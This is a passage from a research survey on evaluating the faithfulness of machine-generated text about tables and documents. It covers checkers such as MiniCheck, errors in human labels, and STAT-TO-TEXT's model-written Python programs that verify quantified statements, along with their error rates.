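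The classifier caught some subtle errors. In one case, the cells contained a film's title, its year and a character's name, but no actor. Two versions of LLaDA each named a wrong actor, and the classifier gave both sentences a contradiction probability above 0.999. Rejecting both sentences was correct, although strictly the cells neither support nor contradict the names.

The human-written reference for this film also names an actor who is not in the cells. Adding five examples to the prompt raised LLaDA's word-overlap score, BLEU, from 11.3 to 22.0 but lowered its entailment score from 0.78 to 0.52. Examples with references like this one may have taught the model to add names that the cells don't contain, although Merimi and colleagues did not test this.

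### MiniCheck and newer checkers

MiniCheck was trained on artificial pairs of documents and claims, some with planted errors. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, its 770-million-parameter version matched GPT-4's accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Later checkers extended this approach. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes one, FactCG, which was trained on claims that require combining several facts from a document.

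LLM-AggreFact tracks how well language models can check whether documents support machine-written statements, according to its *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. It ranks them by balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets. A larger, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scores 77.4%, according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*. In November 2026, *GauntletScore* reported 79.5%, which it describes as matching the best published checkers. Its results ranged from 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, to 91% on REVEAL, which tests the steps in chains of reasoning.

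If a checker with 80% balanced accuracy makes both kinds of error equally often, it accepts 80% of supported statements and 20% of unsupported ones. That false acceptance rate is far lower than the estimated 74% for NLI-Acc, although the two figures come from different kinds of text. But this checker would under-credit a system that is 90% faithful, giving it a score of 74%. These results also provide little evidence about sentences that require counting or comparing table rows.

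MiniCheck does worse on text unlike its training data. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) tested the smaller version on unfinished sentences, where a checker could stop a language model as soon as it makes an error. Its F1 score for detecting unfaithful text was 72.9 on summaries that a language model had deliberately altered, but only 33.3 on text where language models had made errors unprompted. F1 also tends to be lower when errors are rare, and only the first dataset had equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful examples. A classifier trained on unfinished sentences scored 78.1 and 47.6 on the same two datasets.

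### Errors in the human labels

Rankings such as LLM-AggreFact depend on the human labels being right. Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people follow this rule or accept a summary when most of it is correct.

Five language models judged each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, two of which came from LLM-AggreFact. The team then took the minimum and the mean of the verdicts for each summary. The minimum is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful, as the strict rule requires, while the mean gives partial credit. For example, a summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If people follow the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, the human labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

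On two benchmarks, the labels correlated better with the mean for all five judges. On the other two, the mean did better for three of the five. For the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, the correlations were:

| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 |

A wrong verdict on one sentence can change the minimum completely but affects the mean less, so errors by the judges could produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues calculated how accurate the judges had to be to rule this out, and all five were accurate enough in a manual check. The calculation assumes that a judge's errors on different sentences are independent, which may not hold for sentences about the same document.

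The manual review is more direct evidence. The team looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five judges rejected the same sentence. They checked these sentences against the source and found 50% to 89% of them unfaithful, depending on the benchmark. Such summaries made up 2% of those labeled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. The figure for AggreFact-Other was 40%, but it is less reliable because automatic sentence splitting left many fragments there.

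The problem also affects single sentences. One sentence labeled faithful referred to Resolution 20-0386, but the source had 21-0386. The team reviewed 20 sentences that people had labeled faithful even though all five judges had rejected part of each one. They confirmed an error in only nine, so even unanimous judges were often wrong.

Labels like these can favor a lenient metric. Suppose 10% of the summaries labeled faithful contain an error. A perfect checker would reject those summaries and have a balanced accuracy of 95%, while a checker that made the same mistakes as the annotators would score 100%. That 5-point difference is larger than the 2 points between MiniCheck and *GauntletScore*, so labels with this many errors can't reliably rank two checkers that close, though they can still reveal an over-credit as large as NLI-Acc's.

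## 2026: language models write code that checks each sentence

Learned metrics do arithmetic inside a neural network and often get it wrong. SP-Acc avoided this in 2020 by running a program for each sentence, but its parser often chose a program with the wrong meaning. Language models write much better programs than that parser did, so researchers now use them to translate each sentence into a program. In one human check of 2,400 statements about small tables, the programs accepted about 8% of the false statements and rejected about 9% of the true ones. Programs helped less with claims from scientific papers, where vague wording and missing information often caused the errors.

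### How STAT-TO-TEXT works

In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, published in September 2026, Eida and colleagues describe a method called STAT-TO-TEXT:

1. GPT-5.5 makes up 100 tables on subjects such as healthcare, farming and sport. Each has 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns.
2. The model under test reads a table and writes 20 statements about it.
3. The same model receives its statements and the column names, but not the cells. It writes a Python script with one function for each statement.
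4. The script runs on the table. Each function returns true or false, with a short justification.

The score is the share of statements that return true. Eida and colleagues tested four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion.

They withheld the cells in step 3 so that the model would write a general test instead of copying values from the table into its code. But the model then has to guess how the table spells a value such as "arthritis".

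The prompt asks for five kinds of statement, each with an exact condition for being true. These examples, slightly shortened, come from a table of 15 patients:

| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| All asthma patients are non-smokers | No asthma patient smokes |
| No hypertension patient is a smoker | The number of hypertension patients who smoke is 0 |
| At least one diabetes patient smokes | The number of diabetes patients who smoke is 1 or more |
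| Most arthritis patients are non-smokers | More than half of the arthritis patients don't smoke |
| If a patient smokes, their cholesterol is at least 182 | No smoker has cholesterol below 182 |

To test a "most" statement, a program has to count two sets of rows. Let R be the rows that the statement is about and S the rows that have the property. Then:

```
"Most R are S" is true when   |R ∩ S| > |R| / 2
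```

The table has six arthritis patients, and four of them don't smoke. Four is more than half of six, so the statement is true. GPT-OSS 120B also wrote that most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200. These are the patients over 60:

| Age | Cholesterol | Above 200? |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 223 | Yes |
| 68 | 198 | No |
| 76 | 245 | Yes |
| 76 | 179 | No |
| 69 | 178 | No |
| 73 | 233 | Yes |

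A function for this statement could look like this:

```
def check(df):
    over_60 = df[df["age"] > 60]
    high = over_60[over_60["cholesterol_mg_dl"] > 200]
    return len(high) > len(over_60) / 2
```

The first line of the function selects six rows and the second keeps three of them. Three is half of six, not more than half, so the function returns false. GPT-OSS 120B's own check rejected the statement for this reason. An entailment classifier could easily miss the error, because one more matching patient would make the statement true.

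### The human check

Eida and colleagues took 30 random tables for each model and judged all the statements by hand, 600 per model. They report how many statements people and the programs accepted and how often the two agreed, which is enough to work out both kinds of error. For Llama 3.1 8B, people judged 338 statements true, the programs accepted 280, and the verdicts differed on 122:

```
true rejected + false accepted = 122
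true rejected − false accepted = 338 − 280 = 58
```

The programs therefore rejected 90 true statements and accepted 32 false ones. The same calculation for the other models gives this table:

| Model | Judged true by people | Accepted by programs | Agreement | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 46.7% | 79.7% | 90 of 338 (27%) | 32 of 262 (12%) |
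| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% | 68.3% | 91.7% | 46 of 452 (10%) | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92.3% | 89.0% | 96.0% | 22 of 554 (4%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.5% | 94.3% | 97.5% | 14 of 579 (2%) | 1 of 21 (5%) |
| All four | 80.1% | 74.6% | 91.2% | 172 of 1,923 (9%) | 39 of 477 (8%) |

Agreement with people can be misleading when nearly all the statements are true. A check that accepted everything GPT-OSS 120B wrote would have agreed with people 96.5% of the time, only one point less than the programs did. The programs also caught 20 of the 21 false statements, which is better evidence that they work. But with so few false statements, the real false-acceptance rate for this model could be anywhere from almost zero to more than 20%.

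A true statement may also be of little use. The patient table has only one patient with hypertension, so the model's statement "No hypertension patient is a smoker" describes one person. The models' prompt included an instruction to avoid conditions that apply to only one or two people, but checking whether a statement is true doesn't enforce it.

Matching names and numbers to the tables would not have been enough to verify the statements. All of Llama 3.1 8B's statements referred only to things in the tables, but people judged just 56% of them true.

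### Why the scores come out too low

The programs under-credited all four models, by 2 to 10 points. They rejected true statements and accepted false ones at similar rates overall, but about 80% of the statements were true, so they wrongly rejected 172 statements and wrongly accepted 39.

Eida and colleagues conclude that the scores are conservative lower bounds, which is true for these models but not for every system. At the overall rates, the programs would over-credit a system if fewer than about 48% of its statements were true. If only 20% were true, as with the best LogicNLG system in 2020, the system would score about 25%.

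The gap between the true- and false-acceptance rates is about 83 points, compared with an estimated 66 for TAPEX-Acc, so a Rogan-Gladen correction would magnify sampling errors less. But the correction would have to use rates measured with the same model that writes the programs, because programs by Llama 3.1 8B rejected 27% of the true statements, while those by GPT-OSS 120B rejected only 2%.

### How the programs fail

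The study prints four examples of wrong verdicts, all from Llama 3.1 8B. In each case, the program rejected a true statement:

- **"Most" treated as "all".** The statement was that most employees had a performance rating of 4.0 or higher. The program found one employee with 3.8 and returned false.
- **A supporting row treated as a violation.** The statement was that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertilizer. The program found a corn farm that used 611 kg, which proves the statement, and reported it as a violation.
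- **"Or" handled wrongly.** The statement was that every player was a guard, a center or a forward. The program listed all 15 players as violations, although each had one of the three positions. It seems to have treated "or" as "and".
- **A verdict that contradicts its justification.** The statement was that everyone with hypertension was over 40. The program reported no violations but still returned false. This happened in at least eight of the 211 disagreements.

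Some of these mistakes can only make a check stricter. If all the employees have a high rating, then most of them do, so a program that tests "all" instead of "most" will reject some true statements but won't accept a false one. The opposite mistake, testing "at least one" instead of "most", would accept some false statements. Eida and colleagues don't show examples of that kind of mistake, so the cause of the 39 false acceptances is unclear.

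One possible cause is a filter that finds no rows. Suppose a table lists "type 2 diabetes" and the program looks for "diabetes". The program then finds no violations of "All diabetes patients are over 40" and returns true whatever the patients' ages. With the same filter, it would return false for "At least one diabetes patient is over 40". A program could guard against both errors by reporting when it finds no matching rows.

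The justifications make some of these errors easy to spot. A reader who sees "one violation: 3.8" beside a claim about most employees can tell what went wrong. An automatic filter could also catch a verdict of "false" that comes with an empty list of violations.

Llama 3.1 8B needed a much longer prompt than the GPT-OSS models. Its prompt included an instruction to put each comparison in parentheses, since Python otherwise groups the terms of a combined condition in the wrong order. Another instruction was not to treat a diagnosis as a column name. The comparison between model families therefore depends partly on how well each prompt worked.

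### Tables that drop out

Some scripts didn't run, so their tables are missing from the results. GPT-OSS 20B also sometimes used up its output limit on reasoning before writing any statements.

| Model | Tables with statements | Tables left after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 91 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 95 |

Excluding tables whose programs failed to run could bias the scores if tables that are hard to write code for are also hard to describe correctly. GPT-OSS 20B scored 87.3% on its 78 remaining tables. If the programs had run on the other 13, its score could have been between about 75% and 89%. Leaving a table without a verdict is better than inventing one, but a fair comparison should include the number of tables left out.

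### Easy tables, and one model in both roles

The tables were also unusually clean, whereas Wikipedia tables often contain footnotes, totals in the last row and several values in one cell. The prompt for GPT-5.5 required plain numbers, with no currency signs, percent signs or commas inside cells. The statements were easy to check too, because the prompt required the models to use clear logical forms, keep the conditions simple and mostly avoid words such as "likely".

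Each model also checked its own statements. If a model gets the meaning of a column name wrong, it can repeat the mistake in both the statement and the program, and the program may then confirm a false statement. This design makes it impossible to tell whether Llama 3.1 8B's programs did worst because its code was poor or because its statements were harder to translate into code. Having every model check every other model's statements would separate the two explanations.

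### Running code compared with reasoning in words

Du, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, compared four ways for a language model to check a claim about a table:

- **Direct:** the model gives a verdict without explaining it.
- **Step by step:** the model writes out its reasoning first.
- **SQL:** the model alternates between reasoning and running database queries.
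- **Python:** the model writes and runs Python code in several steps.

The SQL and Python methods are not purely execution-based. The model reads the results of its code and then gives the verdict itself, whereas in STAT-TO-TEXT the program's answer is the verdict. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-32B, an open model, before any tuning of the prompts:

| Method | TabFact, harder statements | SciTab | PubHealthTab | MMSci |
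|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 64.1 | 52.9 | 84.4 | 68.2 |
| Step by step | 84.5 | 66.4 | 88.3 | 86.5 |
| SQL | 86.4 | 61.5 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| Python | 85.9 | 58.0 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

SciTab, by Lu and colleagues, contains claims from computer science papers, PubHealthTab contains claims about public health, and MMSci contains claims about scientific tables. All three datasets have a third label, "not enough info", for claims that the table neither supports nor refutes.

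On TabFact, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 20 points, and running code added only another one or two. On SciTab, running code lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points. The differences on the other two datasets are small, and PubHealthTab has only 180 test claims.

Results were similar for five other models. On SciTab, both code methods did worse than step-by-step reasoning for every model. On TabFact, code helped the smaller Qwen3 model and two versions of GPT-4o, but both Gemma 3 models did worse with it. The smaller Qwen3 gained the most, rising from 77.6% to 83.8% with SQL.

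Du and colleagues inspected 20 of the Python method's errors on SciTab to see why code helped so little. Some errors had more than one cause:

- In 14 cases, the problem lay in the data. The claim was subjective or vague, it needed information that the table didn't contain, or its label was wrong.
- In six cases, the problem lay in the code, and four of these programs failed to run.
- In three cases, the model misread the claim or didn't notice that the table lacked the necessary information.

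Better programming could fix the second group but not the first. A program can subtract one accuracy from another exactly, but the result doesn't establish whether the difference is "significant".

The Python method also risked copying errors, because the model often typed the table's values into its code. The functions in STAT-TO-TEXT avoided this by reading the values from the file.

Missing background knowledge also caused errors in step-by-step reasoning. On a sample of SciTab claims, Qwen3-32B sometimes treated a lower error rate as a worse result. A program would contain the same mistake if the model that wrote it didn't know whether lower values were better, and the table may not include that information.

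### Better instructions, and less code

Du and colleagues then used automatic methods to improve the prompts. One method, SIMBA, finds examples on which a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The model compares its successful and failed attempts and writes rules to add to its instructions.

With these rules, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on SciTab rose from 58.0% to 69.2% using Python and from 66.4% to 68.8% using step-by-step reasoning, so the two methods were practically tied. Much of Python's earlier disadvantage therefore came from how this model used the tool. For the other five models, though, Python's best result was still 5 to 6.5 points below that of step-by-step reasoning.

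SIMBA improved the SQL method partly by reducing how often the model used SQL. Before the change, Qwen3-32B used SQL for 90% of SciTab claims, and only 42% of the queries ran successfully. Afterwards it used SQL for about 35% of claims and read simple comparisons straight from the table. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 66.2%.

What the model accepts changes a lot between methods, and accuracy alone doesn't show this. These acceptance rates for Qwen3-32B come from the full counts Du and colleagues give for two methods on TabFact. The last column applies the score formula to a system whose sentences are 60% faithful.

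| Method | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Accuracy | Score for a 60% faithful system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90% | 56% | 64.1% | 77% |
| Direct, with SIMBA | 68% | 30% | 67.6% | 53% |
| Step by step | 85% | 10% | 84.5% | 55% |
| Step by step, with SIMBA | 85% | 9% | 85.2% | 55% |

When the model gave verdicts directly, adding a few instructions raised its accuracy by less than four points but would lower this system's score by about 24, from 17 points too high to 7 points too low. Two research groups could therefore use the same model as a judge, with different instructions, and report very different levels of faithfulness.

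Step-by-step reasoning without code execution accepted only 10% of the false statements. That is close to the rate for STAT-TO-TEXT, so a low false-acceptance rate does not require running code. But TabFact's false statements are edits by crowdworkers, and machine-written errors may be harder to detect. When Llama 3.3 judged sentences about the tables in *FreshTab*, its estimated false-acceptance rate was about 40%.

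### Programs for sentences that people wrote

LogicNLG's reference sentences are a useful test because people wrote them and they are supposed to be true. *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* (Onderková and Dušek, 2026, work in progress) checks them with Prolog, a logic programming language. The method stores each cell as a fact with a row, a column heading and a value, and uses Qwen 3.5 35B to turn each sentence into a query.

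For example, one sentence says that Australia and England have the same number of wins. The query looks up each country's wins and tests whether they are equal. Both have 5, so the query confirms the sentence.

If the program can't find a name, the model suggests an alias, such as "mon" for "Monday". Aliases raised the share of confirmed sentences from about 65% to 80%, so almost half of the initial failures came from differences in naming. If a query fails to run, the model tries to repair it. About 5% of the queries still failed to run after repair.

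The remaining sentences were not all false. Onderková and Dušek examined 20 cases that the program had flagged:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model wrote a faulty query | 10 |
| The sentence contained a wrong name or number | 6 |
| The sentence depended on something the table didn't state | 4 |

If these cases are typical of the unconfirmed 20%, faulty queries made the program wrongly reject about one in ten reference sentences. This rough estimate comes from a small sample, but it is similar to the error rate for true statements in STAT-TO-TEXT.

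The six wrong details matter for older metrics too. One reference sentence gives a population of 72 where the table has 71. Chen and colleagues assumed that every reference sentence was true when they trained the part of SP-Acc that ranks programs. For a sentence like this one, that training would have penalized a correct program for returning false.

Another sentence says the racing driver Felice Bonetto drove two different cars. The table lists a Maserati, an Alfa Romeo 159A and an Alfa Romeo 159M, so a program that counts different names gets three. The sentence is true only if the two Alfa Romeos count as the same car. In such cases, the model proposes an assumption that would make the sentence true, and the program tests the sentence again.

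These assumptions need careful limits, because a model that can add them freely could make almost any false sentence true. In another example, the claim that 20 is more than 60 becomes true if the first number is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit. Onderková and Dušek want to count the missing assumptions, so that a reader can distinguish a sentence that the table supports directly from one that depends on added assumptions.

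### Claims with more than one reading

Checking a sentence with a program requires choosing one exact meaning for the sentence. In the patient table, the lowest systolic blood pressure is 112 and the highest is 156. A statement that every patient's pressure is "between 112 and 156" is true only if "between" includes the endpoints. The program in STAT-TO-TEXT used a Python function that includes them.

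A more realistic case comes from Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents*. A mining company's report lists the water it used in each of seven years and how much of it was reused or recycled. The claim is that reused and recycled water made up 55.82% of operational water use across all years. There are two natural ways to calculate this:

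```
total reused / total used      = 1,099,107 / 1,968,929 = 55.82%
average of the seven yearly percentages                = 55.76%
```

Both calculations are correct, but a program that compares the result with 55.82 to two decimal places will accept the claim only if it uses the first. The wording favors the first reading but doesn't rule out the second.

Saha and colleagues checked claims with language models rather than programs, but the models' errors illustrate choices that a programmer would also face. One claim put a credit facility at $750 million, while the evidence added up to $729.2 million. One model treated the 2.8% difference as an error, while others accepted it as rounding. Code needs a fixed tolerance, and no single value suits both a rounded budget and an exact election result.

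Comparative words cause similar trouble. One claim is that models using one text representation "outperform" models using another. In the table, the first group of models scores higher on some measures and ties on others. A program could require higher scores on every measure or only a higher average, and the two tests would return different verdicts.

*SciLens* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) also relies on language models, and it applies different rules to different words. It rejects a claim containing "all", "only" or "highest" if it finds a single counterexample, but judges words such as "slightly" and "similar" by the general pattern in the table. These rules make the decisions more consistent, but the boundary between a slight difference and a large one is still a matter of judgment.

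### Causes, missing facts and implied meanings

A table usually can't show why something happened. Another of Saha and colleagues' examples says that a company's franchising revenue rose by 40.6% because it had more stores, despite inflation and intense competition. A program can calculate the 40.6% from two revenue figures, but it can't establish from them that the new stores caused the increase.

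*SciLens* separates such a claim into a central part and background, and accepts it if the table supports the central part and doesn't contradict the background. This rule is sensible for checking whether a paper's main result is correct, but it is more lenient than the strict definition of faithfulness. A system that added an invented cause to every correct number could still get a high score.

A sentence can also depend on facts that the table doesn't contain. One LogicNLG sentence says that only one artist is named after a state. To check this, the program needs two facts, that Texas is a state and that no other artist is named after one. Onderková and Dušek's system supplied the first fact but not the second.

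When the table has no relevant column, a program that returns only true or false can't give a good answer. It may crash, or the model may use the wrong column. If it returns false, a reader can't tell whether the table contradicts the sentence or just doesn't mention the subject.

For van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, that difference is one of several that a logical analysis should capture. The analysis tests whether the source implies the text and whether the text implies the source. Suppose the source describes a cheap Italian restaurant:

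| Type | Source implies text? | Text implies source? | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Yes | Yes | An affordable Italian restaurant |
| Too weak | Yes | No | An Italian restaurant |
| Too strong | No | Yes | An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant |
| Independent | No | No | A vegetarian restaurant |
| Contradictory | No, it implies the opposite | No | An affordable Norwegian restaurant |

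The first two types of text are faithful. A sentence about a table is nearly always "too weak" because the task requires it to leave out most of the cells. The other three types are unfaithful, and a program that returns only true or false returns the same result for all three.

People find these types hard to apply. Calò's June 2026 doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, tested this approach on real data with human and LLM annotators. The human annotators had low to modest accuracy, depending on the subject, while the language models showed some promise. A more detailed check would therefore also need better human labels for testing.

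A sentence can pass a correct logical check and still mislead readers. Both asthma patients in the patient table are non-smokers, so a program will correctly accept "At least one asthma patient is a non-smoker", but many readers would conclude that the other one smokes. Van Deemter argues that a check should account for such implied meanings and for metaphors. If a weather report promises "wall-to-wall sunshine", a literal translation into logic might treat the walls as an unsupported detail.

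### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have tested an entailment metric and a model-written program on the same human-labeled, machine-written sentences. STAT-TO-TEXT's false-acceptance rate of 8% is far below the 74% estimated for NLI-Acc, but part of the difference may come from easier tables and clearer statements.

In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested model-written Python on claims from scientific papers, and it did somewhat better than TAPEX. However, the false claims were edited versions of true ones, not mistakes made by a text generator.

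*Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TAPEX with GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step without running code. On new claims about tables from machine learning, materials science, medicine and finance, TAPEX was right 52% to 60% of the time and GPT-4o 82% to 90%. GPT-4o had also written these claims, which may have given it an advantage. On the older SciTab claims, GPT-4o was right only 55% of the time and TAPEX 41%.

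Onderková and Dušek plan to run their programs on the sentences that crowd workers checked for *FreshTab*. Those sentences already have TAPEX scores, so the results could show how many false sentences each method accepts from the same text.
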